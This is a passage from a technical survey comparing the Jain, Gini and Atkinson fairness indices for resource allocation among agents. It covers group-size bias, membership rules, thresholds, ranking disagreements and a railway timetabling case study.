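Quessongo and colleagues plan over 24 hours, choosing export limits that minimise the largest fraction of available energy that any producer loses over the day. In their main case, no producer loses more than 11.3%. At hour 14, when solar output peaks, the limits are very uneven. Many producers could each export about 0.26 megawatts without overloading the grid, but two have limits close to zero. An index computed on that hour alone would leave out each producer's losses during the rest of the day, which the method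 takes into account.

A long period can also hide unequal participation. *FairTest* describes a predator that falls behind and rejoins the chase near the end. Its total reward may be close to the others', so J looks normal even though the predator took little part in the capture.

The right period depends largely on how long an agent can wait. A customer running overnight calculations may not mind having the machine only every other day, but a hospital that needs results each morning would. If the acceptable wait is uncertain, reporting the lowest daily score alongside the score for the whole period would at least show whether agents took turns or split the machine equally every day.

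## How the number of agents changes the scores

Researchers often compare scores from groups of different sizes, such as the fish markets with 8 and 12 harvesters. *Convergence Properties of PF-Exec* gives this as a reason for reporting the Jain index, describing its scale as "directly comparable with the literature".

The same score can mean different things in groups of different sizes. The most unequal allocation possible has a J of 0.5 with two agents and 0.01 with a hundred. The phrase "population-size independence" can refer to two properties, and neither removes this problem. In Jain, Chiu and Hawe's 1984 report, it means that the formula works for any number of users. Replication invariance is a stronger property: the score stays the same when every agent and its share are duplicated. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 3) have the same J (0.80), G (0.25) and A (0.134 at ε = 1).

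### The worst attainable score

Inequality is greatest when one agent holds the total T and the other N − 1 agents hold nothing. The Jain index is then 1/N. The Gini coefficient is G = 2(N − 1)T/(2N × T) = 1 − 1/N, because N − 1 pairs of agents differ by T and all other pairs are equal.

For the Atkinson index with ε below 1, the equality score when k agents share everything equally is (k/N)^(ε/(1−ε)). Setting k to 1 gives the highest possible value of the index:

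A = 1 − N^(−ε/(1−ε))

When one of N agents receives the whole resource, the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 is 1 − 1/N, the same as the Gini coefficient. At ε = 1 or above, the Atkinson index is 1 for any N above 1.

| N | Lowest J | Highest G | Highest A, ε = 0.25 | Highest A, ε = 0.5 | Highest A, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.206 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.875 | 1 |
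| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.785 | 0.990 | 1 |

The limits matter most in small groups and at low values of ε. An A of 0.2 at ε = 0.25 is almost the worst possible result for two agents but far from the worst for a hundred.

No index that satisfies both replication invariance and the transfer principle can have the same worst score for every N. Replication invariance requires (0, 2) and (0, 0, 2, 2) to have the same score. If one of the agents with 2 units then gives them to the other, the result is (0, 0, 0, 4), which the transfer principle requires to be scored as more unequal. The worst score for four agents must therefore be worse than the worst score for two. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 has the same worst score for every N only because it breaks the transfer principle when someone has nothing. A is 1 for all three allocations.

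### The N/(N − 1) correction

Many analysts multiply the Gini coefficient by N/(N − 1), which raises its maximum to 1. The corrected coefficient excludes comparisons of an agent with itself.

Multiplying the Gini index G by n/(n − 1) to correct for the number of agents means that G is no longer replication invariant, so duplicating every agent changes the score. The correction doubles G from 0.25 to 0.50 for (1, 3), but raises it only to 0.33 for (1, 1, 3, 3). The larger group scores lower because each agent has the same allocation as one of the other three, so a third of the comparisons show no gap, whereas with two agents every comparison is between 1 and 3.

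Rescaling the Jain index to run from 0 to 1 has the same drawback. The rescaled index, (NJ − 1)/(N − 1), is 0.60 for (1, 3) and 0.73 for (1, 1, 3, 3).

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, defend replication invariance because they think an index should converge as we draw more values from the same distribution. Their subject is signal processing, where engineers want to know whether a few components carry most of a signal's energy. They test 15 measures against six properties, including replication invariance, and find that only the uncorrected Gini coefficient has all six. The Jain index would also have all six, but it is not among the 15. Their list does include a close relative, equal to 1/√(NJ), which is not replication invariant because copying a group doubles N and leaves J unchanged.

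The choice between the two versions of G is still in dispute. Muñoz, Moya-Fernández and Álvarez-Verdejo (2023), in *Exploring and correcting the bias in the estimation of the Gini measure*, explain that the many definitions of the coefficient agree for continuous distributions but not for lists of separate values. They also describe a third version, which uses the fraction F of agents who have no more than a given agent:

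G = 2Σ(x × F)/Σx − 1

For the running example (4, 8, 12, 16), the values of F are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and this formula gives 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary coefficient and 0.33 for the corrected one. When all shares differ, the formula's result exceeds the ordinary coefficient by 1/N. When all shares are equal, F is 1 for everyone and the formula gives 1, which would normally indicate extreme inequality. Muñoz and colleagues point out that counting ties as half in F removes this problem and restores the ordinary coefficient.

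The choice between the ordinary and corrected versions should depend on the purpose of the calculation. If the list contains every agent and the researcher wants to know how evenly they shared this total, there is no sampling error to correct, and the ordinary coefficient keeps comparisons consistent when groups merge. The correction is useful when the agents are a sample from a larger population, or when the researcher wants to know how unequal an allocation process tends to be regardless of group size.

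### Why small groups tend to look more equal

Suppose an allocator divides a total among N agents by cutting it at N − 1 random points. On average, this gives the same proportions as drawing each agent's share independently from an exponential distribution. The method is equally random for any N, but small groups score as more equal on the indices.

| N | Average G | Average corrected G | Average A (ε = 1) | Average CV² |
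|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.215 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.434 | 0.980 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 1 |

The Gini and Atkinson columns follow from formulas in *Expectations of some ratio-type estimators under the gamma distribution* (Shih, 2025). For gamma distributions, a family of skewed distributions that includes the exponential, the corrected Gini coefficient equals the true value on average at every sample size. Shih proves this using the fact that, for independent gamma shares, the proportions in which agents divide a total do not depend on the size of the total. The ordinary coefficient is therefore too low by a fraction 1/N on average. The Atkinson index is also too low, by an amount that depends on the shape of the distribution.

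The Jain index, J, also moves toward inequality as the number of agents, N, grows. Under random cutting, its average falls from π/4 (0.785) with two agents toward 0.5, the large-group limit that *The Optimization Trilemma* derives for independent shares. The paper cautions that shares may not be independent when agents coordinate their decisions, as they do in most systems of interest.

Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, found that the coefficient is biased downward in small samples from three common income distributions, and argued that the bias is much more general. He warned that it had often misled economists about whether industries were becoming more concentrated. For example, if some firms leave an industry, its Gini coefficient may fall simply because fewer firms remain.

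The effect can be considerable. *The Bias of Inequality Measures in Very Small Samples* (Giles, 2005) describes Deltas's data on 101 shipping cartels from the early twentieth century, which had between 2 and 24 members and 6.2 on average. The raw coefficients were too low by 40.1% on average, with a range from 4.3% to 100%. The ends of this range match the correction, which raises the raw value by a fraction 1/(N − 1), or 4.3% for 24 firms and 100% for two.

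Giles concludes that half the squared CV, which carries the same information as the Jain index, is biased upwards in very small samples. This conflicts with earlier work by Robert Breunig, and Giles's argument seems to contain a mistake. Giles approximates the index around the case where all values are equal and the index is 0. This gives an approximation of the expected index, not of its bias (the expected index minus the true value). The leading term is (N − 1)/N times the true value, which implies a downward bias of 1/N of that value.

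The corrected Gini coefficient can also be wrong on average. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, show that this happens for two standard distributions of whole numbers, the Poisson and the geometric. This matters for allocators that hand out tasks, which come in whole numbers. If two recipients each get a random Poisson number of tasks with a mean of one, the corrected coefficient averages 0.549, while the true value is 0.524. The correction is still worthwhile here because the ordinary coefficient is much further off, averaging 0.274.

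The corrected Gini coefficient can still be too low when a few agents hold very large shares. In simulations with samples of 50, Muñoz and colleagues found almost no bias in the corrected coefficient for gamma distributions, but for distributions with heavy tails, such as the Pareto, the estimates were as much as 25% too low. The correction multiplies the coefficient by 50/49, which adds only about 2%, so it cannot make up for the very rich agents that most small samples miss. Muñoz and colleagues recommend resampling methods, which estimate the bias by recalculating the coefficient on many altered versions of the sample.

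Similar remedies exist for the Atkinson index. *Closed-form formulas for the biases of the Theil and Atkinson index estimators* (2025) estimates the shape of a gamma distribution from the sample and uses it to calculate and remove the bias. The correction works well in the paper's simulations, but the simulated data also come from gamma distributions. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) takes a more general approach and notes that inequality measures can be biased upward or downward.

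If harvesters' earnings in the fish market were independent draws from the same gamma distribution, the average G would be 7/8 of its true value with 8 harvesters and 11/12 with 12. G would therefore be about 5% higher on average in the larger market. A difference of that size would be weak evidence that the pricing agent treats larger groups less equally.

### Who counts as a member

An analyst must also decide whether to include agents who received nothing. Adding one such agent raises N by 1 but leaves Σx and Σx² unchanged, which multiplies Jain's index J by N/(N + 1).

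The Gini-based score, 1 − G, is also multiplied by N/(N + 1). Because the new agent receives nothing, its gap with each existing agent equals that agent's share, which adds 2Σx to the sum of gaps over ordered pairs. The new coefficient is therefore (NG + 1)/(N + 1). The Atkinson-based score, 1 − A, equals (Σ√x)²/(N Σx) at ε = 0.5. Only N changes in this formula, so the factor is again N/(N + 1). For other values of ε below 1, the factor is N/(N + 1) raised to the power ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 1 or above, the score drops to 0.

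| Allocation | J | 1 − G | 1 − A (ε = 0.5) | 1 − A (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 8, 12, 16) | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.944 | 0.885 |
| (0, 4, 8, 12, 16) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.756 | 0 |

Hurley and Rickard prove that adding an agent with nothing increases inequality on any index that has scale invariance, replication invariance and the transfer principle. The allocation (1, 3) shows how the proof works. Three copies of it, (1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3), have the same index value as the original. The fifth agent then splits its 1 unit equally between the other two agents with 1, and the sixth splits its 3 units equally between the other two with 3, which gives (1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0). Both agents give to others who have at least as much as they do, so inequality rises. Dividing by 1.5 gives (1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0), which is two copies of (1, 3, 0). Therefore, (1, 3, 0) is more unequal than (1, 3).

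It is easy to count the wrong set of agents when an allocator consistently ignores some of them. In *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention*, Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings (2021) study agents that compete for resources such as parking spaces and can each get at most one. They observe that efficient allocations usually serve only a fixed subset of the agents. Suppose 60 of 100 drivers always get an equally good space and the other 40 never get one. Jain's index is 0.6 if it is calculated over all the drivers, but 1 if it is calculated from a log of occupied spaces, which omits the 40 without one.

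Agents may also leave because of how the system treats them. *The Optimization Trilemma* warns that agents who bear an unfair share of the costs may lose their incentive to take part. If the customer who received 0 in (0, 10, 10, 10) closes their account, J rises from 0.75 to 1, although nobody has gained anything. Keeping the list of members fixed from the start of the period prevents this.

Including everyone who could use the system can also make an even allocation score as unequal. A computing service with 100 active customers and 900 dormant accounts would have a J of at most 0.1 if it counted them all, even if all the active customers received equal shares. A reasonable rule is to include every agent who wanted the resource and was eligible for it, whether or not they got any. When there are fewer items than eligible agents, some agents must receive nothing, even under a fair lottery.

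### Thresholds across group sizes

Some researchers set limits on these scores. Du and colleagues include a minimum for J and a maximum for G in their statement of the quota problem, although their scheduler solves a simplified version without them. A fixed limit allows very different allocations in groups of different sizes.

If one agent gets nothing and the others share equally, J is (N − 1)/N. The table also shows what a minimum J of 0.9 permits.

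| N | J with one agent excluded | Agents who can get nothing at J = 0.9 | Most that one agent can get at J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.5 times the mean |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.0 times the mean |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10 | 4.3 times the mean |
| 500 | 0.998 | 50 | 8.4 times the mean |

With three agents, a minimum J of 0.9 rules out excluding anyone. With 500, it allows the allocator to exclude 50 agents, or to give one agent more than eight times the mean. *FairTest* uses a threshold of 0.80 for three predators. With six agents, an episode would still pass that threshold if one agent got nothing and the other five got equal shares, since J would be 0.83.

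Switching indices does not make one agent's exclusion much easier to detect in a large group. If one agent receives nothing and the rest receive equal shares, the Jain index, 1 − G, and 1 − A at ε = 0.5 are all (N − 1)/N. The corrected Gini score and the rescaled Jain index are both (N − 2)/(N − 1), which is 0.50 for three agents, 0.89 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. At ε = 1, the Atkinson index is 1 whenever any agent receives nothing, regardless of group size, so it is the same for one excluded agent as for 50.

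The same J threshold can be used for groups of any size if it is meant to limit the proportion of agents who receive nothing, since excluding 10% of the agents and treating the rest equally always gives a J of 0.9. A threshold meant to ensure that every agent receives something must rise with N. An allocation that leaves any agent with nothing can score at most 1 − 1/N, so a J above that value guarantees that everyone receives a share.

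Guaranteeing that nobody falls more than 50% below the mean requires an even higher J, at least 0.889 with three agents, 0.973 with ten and 0.9995 with 500. In large groups, ordinary variation among agents would usually push J below that level even if nobody was badly off. Setting a minimum share is simpler and does not reject allocations for harmless differences.

Anyone publishing one of these scores should state N, the rule for deciding who belongs to the group, and the formula, including ε for the Atkinson index and whether the Gini coefficient has the N/(N − 1) correction. They should also report the smallest share as a fraction of the mean. If 499 agents share equally and one gets nothing, Jain's index is 0.998, but the smallest share is 0, which makes the exclusion obvious.

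## Where the three indices rank allocations differently

The Jain index, the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index may rank two allocations in opposite orders even when they are computed on the same list of shares. These disagreements come from the formulas. Other disagreements arise when analysts compute the indices on different quantities, such as accepted and refused energy. The Lorenz curve shows when disagreements due to the formulas are possible.

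### When all three must agree

When every agent has a positive share, all three indices rank one allocation as more equal than another if its Lorenz curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere. Their rankings can differ only when the curves cross.

Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, credit Atkinson and Kolm with showing how ranking distributions of a fixed total by their Lorenz curves corresponds to ranking them by social welfare. Atkinson's 1970 result covered welfare functions that value each agent's share separately and add up the values. The welfare function behind the Gini coefficient does not have this form, because it weights each share by the agent's rank. In 1973, Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and David Starrett extended the result to a much wider class of functions that includes the Gini welfare function, as did Michael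 Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz.

The indices agree because a series of transfers from richer to poorer agents can always turn the allocation with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve. For example, the running totals from the poorest agent upwards are 4, 12, 24 and 40 for the allocation (4, 8, 12, 16) and 7, 16, 27 and 40 for (7, 9, 11, 13), so the second curve is higher at every inner point. If the agent with 16 gives 3 units to the agent with 4, and the agent with 12 gives 1 unit to the agent with 8, the first allocation becomes the second. Each transfer lowers measured inequality on any index that obeys the transfer principle. Here J rises from 0.833 to 0.952, G falls from 0.250 to 0.125, and A at ε = 1 falls from 0.115 to 0.026.

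If the two allocations have different totals, rescaling one gives both the same mean. If they have different numbers of agents, each group can be copied until the numbers match. Scale invariance and replication invariance ensure that neither step changes an index. Schwartz and Winship explain in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that accepting these two properties and the transfer principle amounts to accepting the Lorenz ranking.

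Only the Atkinson index at ε = 1 or above requires every agent's share to be positive. It gives the same value to any two allocations that each leave an agent with nothing.

The theorem does not cover every common measure of inequality. The standard deviation of the logarithms of income violates the transfer principle, so it can contradict the Lorenz ranking even when the curves do not cross. Schwartz and Winship give the example of ten people, nine with $1 each and one with $1 million. If the millionaire gives $500,000 to one of the others, the Lorenz curve rises, but the standard deviation of the logarithms increases from 1.80 to 2.28.

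The curves cannot cross when there are only two agents, because each curve has only one inner point, and one curve must be higher unless they are identical. The indices can therefore disagree only when there are three or more agents. The curves also cannot cross when, in each allocation, some agents share everything equally and the others get nothing. Each curve is flat at first and then rises in a straight line, and it is higher when more agents receive something. If k of N agents share equally, the equality scores J, 1 − G and 1 − A at ε = 0.5 all equal k/N.

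### How often the curves cross

Lorenz curves often cross in real data. Schwartz and Winship used figures that the economist Simon Kuznets had collected on incomes in 12 countries around 1950. The curves crossed for 50 of the 66 pairs of countries.

Atkinson showed in 1970 that for any such pair, two indices with the standard properties rank the countries differently, though they need not both be among the three in general use. The coefficient of variation always ranks distributions in the same order as the Jain index. In an earlier version of their work, Schwartz and Winship reported that it disagreed with the Gini coefficient on only ten pairs. Their published index values can also be used to count the disagreements for the Atkinson index. The table leaves out pairs that tie at three decimal places.

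| Index | Pairs ranked differently from G | Pairs ranked differently from J |
|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | – |
| A, ε = 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| A, ε = 1 | 6 | 16 |
| A, ε = 2 | 19 | 29 |

At ε = 0.5, the Atkinson index ranks these countries almost exactly as the Gini coefficient does. At ε = 2, it ranks nearly half of all pairs differently from the Jain index. The choice of ε can thus affect the ranking more than the choice between the Atkinson index and the Gini coefficient.

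The indices rank India and Sweden differently because they give different weight to the bottom and top of the income distribution. The poorest fifth of the population received 7.8% of income in India and 3.2% in Sweden, while the richest twentieth received 33.5% in India and 20.1% in Sweden. Sweden was more equal by the Jain index (0.568 against 0.351) and the Gini coefficient (0.425 against 0.451). India was slightly more equal by the Atkinson index at ε = 1 (0.295 against 0.303) and clearly more equal at ε = 2 (0.397 against 0.540).

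### What a small transfer is worth

The effect of a single transfer explains the different balances. Suppose an agent with b units gives a very small amount δ to a poorer agent with a units, and nobody changes rank. If the poorer agent has rank i and the richer one rank j, the measures fall by these amounts:

CV²: 2δ(b − a) / (N × mean²)

G: 2δ(j − i) / (N Σx)

A at ε = 1: (1 − A) × (δ/N) × (1/a − 1/b)

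The first formula follows from expanding the two squares, and the second from the rank form of the Gini coefficient. The third holds because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, and a small gain δ raises the logarithm of a by δ/a. For other values of ε, a^(−ε) − b^(−ε) replaces 1/a − 1/b.

The size of a small transfer's effect depends on the gap between the two agents' amounts for the Jain index, the gap between their ranks for the Gini coefficient, and the gap between the reciprocals of their amounts for the Atkinson index at ε = 1. Suppose six agents have (2, 4, 20, 21, 22, 51), and an allocator can make one small transfer.

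| From | To | Gap in amounts | Gap in ranks | 1/a − 1/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **0.250** |
| 22 | 20 | 2 | **2** | 0.005 |
| 51 | 22 | **29** | 1 | 0.026 |

An allocator that maximises the Jain index would take from the agent with 51. An allocator that minimises the Gini index would choose the transfer from the agent with 22 to the agent with 20, which almost nobody would consider urgent. An allocator that minimises the Atkinson index would help the poorest agent, even though the units come from the second poorest.

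Atkinson wrote in 1970 that the Gini coefficient gives more weight to transfers in the centre of a typical distribution than to those at its ends, and many authors have repeated this. Gastwirth disputes it in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*. A small transfer between neighbours in the ranking has the same effect anywhere in the distribution. A transfer from the richest agent to the poorest has the largest effect, twice that of a transfer from the richest to the median agent.

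Both claims are right, but Atkinson's concerns transfers across a given gap in amounts, and Gastwirth's concerns transfers across a given number of ranks.

Gastwirth also shows that when one agent gains and nobody loses, G falls in a large population if the recipient is below the percentile 50 + 50G. If G is 0.30, for example, a small gain for anyone in the lower 65% lowers G. The thresholds for the other two indices are amounts rather than percentiles: the fair allocation mark for J, and the mean for A at ε = 1.

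The indices can give conflicting results when an agent between these thresholds receives more. Suppose four agents have (4, 8, 11, 17) and the third receives one extra unit. J rises from 0.816 to 0.819 and G falls from 0.2625 to 0.2622, so both indicate more equality. A rises from 0.120 to 0.123, indicating less equality, because the recipient already had more than the mean of 10.

There are arguments for each way of weighting transfers. Kolm's *principle of diminishing transfer* requires that a transfer across a given gap in amounts count for more when both agents are poorer. The Atkinson index satisfies this principle for every ε above 0. *The Principle of Strong Diminishing Transfer* (Chateauneuf, Gajdos and Wilthien, 2002) describes a problem with it. In the allocation (4, 12, 14, 16, 20), for example, the agent with 12 could give a little to the agent with 4, or the agent with 20 could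 give the same amount to the agent with 12. The gap is 8 in both cases, so the principle favours the first transfer. But the first transfer takes from the second-poorest agent and leaves the combined share of the two poorest unchanged, while the second takes from the richest agent and increases that share.

At ε = 1, the first transfer lowers the Atkinson index about five times as much as the second. The second lowers the Gini index three times as much as the first, because it crosses three ranks. Both transfers raise Jain's index by the same amount.

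A rival principle, *dual diminishing transfer*, requires a transfer across a given number of ranks to count for more when the ranks are lower. The Gini coefficient satisfies it only weakly, because such a transfer has the same effect at all ranks. Chateauneuf and colleagues object that this principle ignores the gap between the amounts. They prove that, within a broad family of welfare functions that can depend on both amounts and ranks, only the ordinary mean satisfies both principles, and the mean ignores inequality. They call the choice between the principles "a matter of taste".

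The right weighting may also depend on what the agents receive. Schwartz and Winship argue that the coefficient of variation is less suitable for income because it gives equal weight to transfers at all levels, but they think it may suit other variables. When a learning agent balances load across identical machines, a 10% gap between two busy machines may matter as much as the same gap between two nearly idle ones. The case for giving extra weight to the smallest shares is stronger when the shares are food or medical care.

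### Mirror images

Four agents can share 40 units as (1, 13, 13, 13), which leaves one far behind, or as (7, 7, 7, 19), which puts one far ahead. The Jain index is 0.787 and the Gini index is 0.225 for both allocations, but the Atkinson index at ε = 1 is 0.315 for the first and 0.102 for the second.

The allocations (1, 13, 13, 13) and (19, 7, 7, 7) are mirror images around their mean of 10. One agent is 9 units below the mean in the first and 9 units above it in the second. Reflecting an allocation leaves the mean and the size of every gap between agents unchanged. The Jain index and the Gini coefficient depend on nothing else, so neither can distinguish one large shortfall from an equally large surplus. The Atkinson index can, because it gives more weight to a gap when the amounts are small.

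This difference matters when 1 unit of a service is too little to be useful, because an auditor who used only J and G would have no reason to prefer the allocation in which everyone has at least 7.

### A voting cycle

Using several indices and following the majority can fail even when comparing only three allocations of the same 40 units among four agents.

| Allocation | J | G | A (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
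| P = (4, 8, 12, 16) | **0.833** | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| Q = (2, 12, 13, 13) | 0.823 | **0.2125** | 0.202 |
| R = (7, 7, 7, 19) | 0.787 | 0.225 | **0.102** |

Each index ranks a different allocation as the most equal. From most to least equal, the order is P, Q, R on the Jain index; Q, R, P on the Gini coefficient; and R, P, Q on the Atkinson index.

The formulas for small transfers help explain these orders. R has the largest single departure from the mean, and the Jain index squares such departures. Three of Q's agents have nearly equal allocations, so few of its pairs have a large gap and its G is low. But Q's poorest agent has only 2 units, which the Atkinson index penalises heavily.

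Suppose an analyst compares the allocations in pairs and prefers whichever one a majority of the indices ranks higher. P beats Q on J and A, Q beats R on J and G, and R beats P on G and A. Whichever allocation the analyst chooses, a majority of the indices ranks another one higher. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle among human voters in the eighteenth century.

Averaging the three equality scores avoids the cycle but introduces another arbitrary choice. The average is 0.823 for P, 0.820 for R and 0.803 for Q, so P narrowly ranks first. Changing ε from 1 to 2 puts R first, with 0.798 against 0.784 for P. An average of indices also has no clear interpretation, unlike the fraction of welfare lost or the expected gap between two agents.

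### What the variance can settle

Even when Lorenz curves cross, a firm conclusion is sometimes possible. *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks and Foster, 1987) studies indices that give more weight to transfers lower down the distribution. An index is *transfer-sensitive* if measured inequality always falls when two simultaneous transfers leave the variance unchanged, one from a richer to a poorer agent and the other from a poorer to a richer agent higher up the distribution.

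An index is transfer-sensitive if it always shows less inequality after a transfer from a richer to a poorer recipient low in the distribution is combined with a reverse transfer higher up that keeps the mean and variance unchanged. Every Atkinson index with ε above 0 meets this condition. The Jain index does not, because it depends only on the mean and variance and so stays the same. The Gini coefficient does not either, because it can rise or fall depending on how many ranks each transfer crosses.

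Suppose two allocations have the same mean and their Lorenz curves cross once. The allocation whose curve starts higher gives the poorest agents a larger share. Shorrocks and Foster showed that all transfer-sensitive indices rank this allocation as more equal if and only if its variance is no larger than the other's. When the means differ, the same result holds with the coefficient of variation in place of the variance.

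The mirror images (7, 7, 7, 19) and (1, 13, 13, 13) are a simple case. Both have a variance of 27, and their Lorenz curves cross once, with the curve for (7, 7, 7, 19) starting higher. The Atkinson index therefore ranks (7, 7, 7, 19) as more equal for every value of ε.

P and Q also have curves that cross once. The running totals are 4, 12, 24 and 40 for P and 2, 14, 27 and 40 for Q, so the curve for P starts higher. P has the lower variance, at 20 against 21.5 for Q. Every Atkinson index must therefore rank P as more equal, as the Jain index does. Only the Gini coefficient ranks Q as more equal.

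Whether P or R is more equal depends on how much the analyst cares about the poorest agent, so the data alone cannot settle it. The curve for R starts higher, but R has a variance of 27. The Atkinson index ranks P as more equal when ε is below about 0.46 and R as more equal when ε is above that value.

The Jain index is therefore useful even to someone who prefers the Atkinson index. If the Lorenz curves cross once and J is at least as high for the allocation whose curve starts higher, the Atkinson ranking is the same for every ε. If J is lower for that allocation, the ranking can depend on ε.

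### Nearly equal allocations

The Jain and Atkinson indices tend to rank allocations the same way when shares are nearly equal. In that range, 1 − J is approximately CV² and A is approximately ε × CV²/2, so ε affects the size of A but hardly affects the ranking.

If every agent moves halfway towards the mean, G falls by half, whereas 1 − J and A fall to about a quarter, because the Gini coefficient is proportional to the gaps rather than to their squares. G also depends on ranks, so it can disagree with the other two indices however small the gaps are.

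Shrinking every departure from the mean in P, Q and R to a tenth of its size shows both effects.

| Allocation | J | G | A (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9.4, 9.8, 10.2, 10.6) | **0.9980** | 0.0250 | **0.00100** |
| (9.2, 10.2, 10.3, 10.3) | 0.9979 | **0.0213** | 0.00111 |
| (9.7, 9.7, 9.7, 10.9) | 0.9973 | 0.0225 | 0.00130 |

The Atkinson index now ranks the allocations in the same order as the Jain index, which removes the voting cycle. The Gini ranking is unchanged. The Atkinson and Jain indices now provide almost the same information, so their agreement is weak evidence that the first allocation is best.

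### Setting limits on two indices at once

A designer can require allocations to meet limits on more than one index instead of ranking them. For example, the limits on J and G in the quota problem of Du and colleagues are meant to protect against bias among agents and against centralised dominance. Using two limits avoids voting cycles, but every available allocation may fail at least one of them. With a minimum J of 0.83 and a maximum G of 0.22, P fails on G, Q fails on J, and R fails on both.

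A minimum J can also make a maximum G redundant. Because the Gini coefficient is proportional to the covariance between shares and ranks, and a correlation cannot exceed 1, G is at most CV/√3, or 0.58 times the CV. A minimum J of 0.9 keeps the CV at or below 0.333, and therefore G at or below 0.192, so adding a maximum G of 0.25 would have no effect.

The reverse does not hold, particularly in large groups. Suppose one of 500 agents has 19.4% of the total and the others share the rest equally. G is only 0.192, but J is 0.05. A designer worried about one agent dominating the system should therefore rely on the limit for J rather than the one for G.

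### Railway timetables optimised with each index

*Towards Equitable Rail Service Allocation Through Fairness-Oriented Timetabling in Liberalized Markets* (Muñoz-Valero, Moreno-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of optimising for each index in turn. In its simulation, five railway companies compete for track, and an infrastructure manager decides which of their requested services to run. Each company weights its requests by importance, with the weights adding up to 100%, so a company that receives services worth 40% has got 40% of what it wanted, by its own priorities.

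Over 100 rounds, a genetic algorithm recombined and altered candidate timetables and kept the better ones. When services conflicted, a separate step favoured the worst-off company. The algorithm maximised revenue multiplied by an equality score: J, 1 − G, or 1 − A at ε = 0.5. For comparison, it also maximised revenue alone.

Muñoz-Valero and colleagues considered three markets. In the balanced market, each company was entitled to 20% of capacity. Entitlements ranged from 10% to 30% in the semi-balanced market and from 5% to 55% in the unbalanced one. They ran the algorithm five times for each combination of market and objective.

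The inequity measure used to compare the timetables is the sum of the gaps in importance between every pair of companies, divided by the largest possible sum. The table gives the mean of this measure over the five runs, with the median in brackets.

| Objective | Balanced | Semi-balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue × J | 1.75% (1.23%) | 5.21% (4.47%) | 16.93% (16.90%) |
| Revenue × (1 − G) | 2.04% (2.01%) | 1.93% (1.84%) | 17.13% (17.16%) |
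| Revenue × (1 − A) | 7.62% (4.76%) | 8.08% (3.82%) | 17.21% (16.66%) |
| Revenue alone | 29.81% (29.28%) | 26.06% (18.84%) | 76.74% (76.20%) |

All three indices led to much lower inequity than maximising revenue alone, but they also reduced average revenue by 38% to 63%. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs, so the trade-off is well supported for this simulated market.

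The differences between the indices are much less certain. In the balanced market, the means for Jain and Gini differ by 0.29 percentage points, while the standard deviation between the Jain runs is 1.48. Much of the high Atkinson mean comes from one run, which gave four companies between 46.5% and 51.6% of what they wanted and the fifth 18.4%, for an inequity of 23.46%. The other four runs average 3.66%. A similar run, with an inequity of 27.54%, raises the Atkinson mean in the semi-balanced market. By the median, Atkinson does better than Jain there and better than both other indices in the unbalanced market.

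Such runs may be a real risk of using the Atkinson index at ε = 0.5, which does not penalise near-exclusion heavily. But five runs are too few to estimate how often poor runs occur. The Jain objective also produced one fairly poor run in each of the first two markets. The experiment does not show how an Atkinson index with a higher ε would perform.

Muñoz-Valero and colleagues also raised each company's importance to a power before computing the indices, using 25 for Jain and Atkinson and 10 for Gini. The approximations for nearly equal shares suggest that this helps because J and A barely respond to small gaps. Raising the amounts to the power 25 makes small proportional gaps about 25 times as large, and 1 − J about 625 times as large. However, the indices then measure the transformed numbers, and a difference between the Jain and Gini results could come from the different powers instead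 of the formulas.

The researchers chose the powers by testing five values in the unbalanced market, where the optimiser had little room to affect the result. In all 15 final fairness runs there, the three smallest companies received 45.94%, 25.67% and 49.24%. With those three percentages fixed, inequity cannot fall below 15.7%, whatever the other two companies receive. Most of the measured inequity in that market therefore reflects a shortage of feasible requests, which the paper mentions as a limitation, and provides little evidence about which index works best.

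The inequity measure is close to the Gini coefficient, G. For five companies, it equals G multiplied by the mean importance and by 25/6. It therefore depends on the gaps between companies in the same way as G, but it also falls if every company receives proportionally less. Muñoz-Valero and colleagues used it both to choose the powers and to judge the results, so their comparison of the indices is not neutral.

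Two timetables from the balanced market show how much this can matter. One came from a run that optimised the Jain index and the other from a run that optimised Atkinson. The table shows each measure calculated from the importances without raising them to a power.

| Objective in the run | Importance received (%) | Inequity | G | J | A (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue × J | 33.35, 38.64, 39.66, 39.07, 39.16 | **4.38%** | **0.0277** | 0.9962 | 0.0010 |
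| Revenue × (1 − A) | 40.81, 41.79, 40.56, 35.97, 38.15 | 4.77% | 0.0290 | **0.9971** | **0.0007** |

The first timetable is more equal by the inequity measure and the Gini coefficient, while the second is more equal by the Jain and Atkinson indices. Optimising the Atkinson index therefore produced a more equal timetable, as measured by the Jain index, than optimising the Jain index did in this run. Within each timetable the companies receive similar amounts, so it is not surprising that the Jain and Atkinson indices agree with each other and differ from the Gini coefficient.

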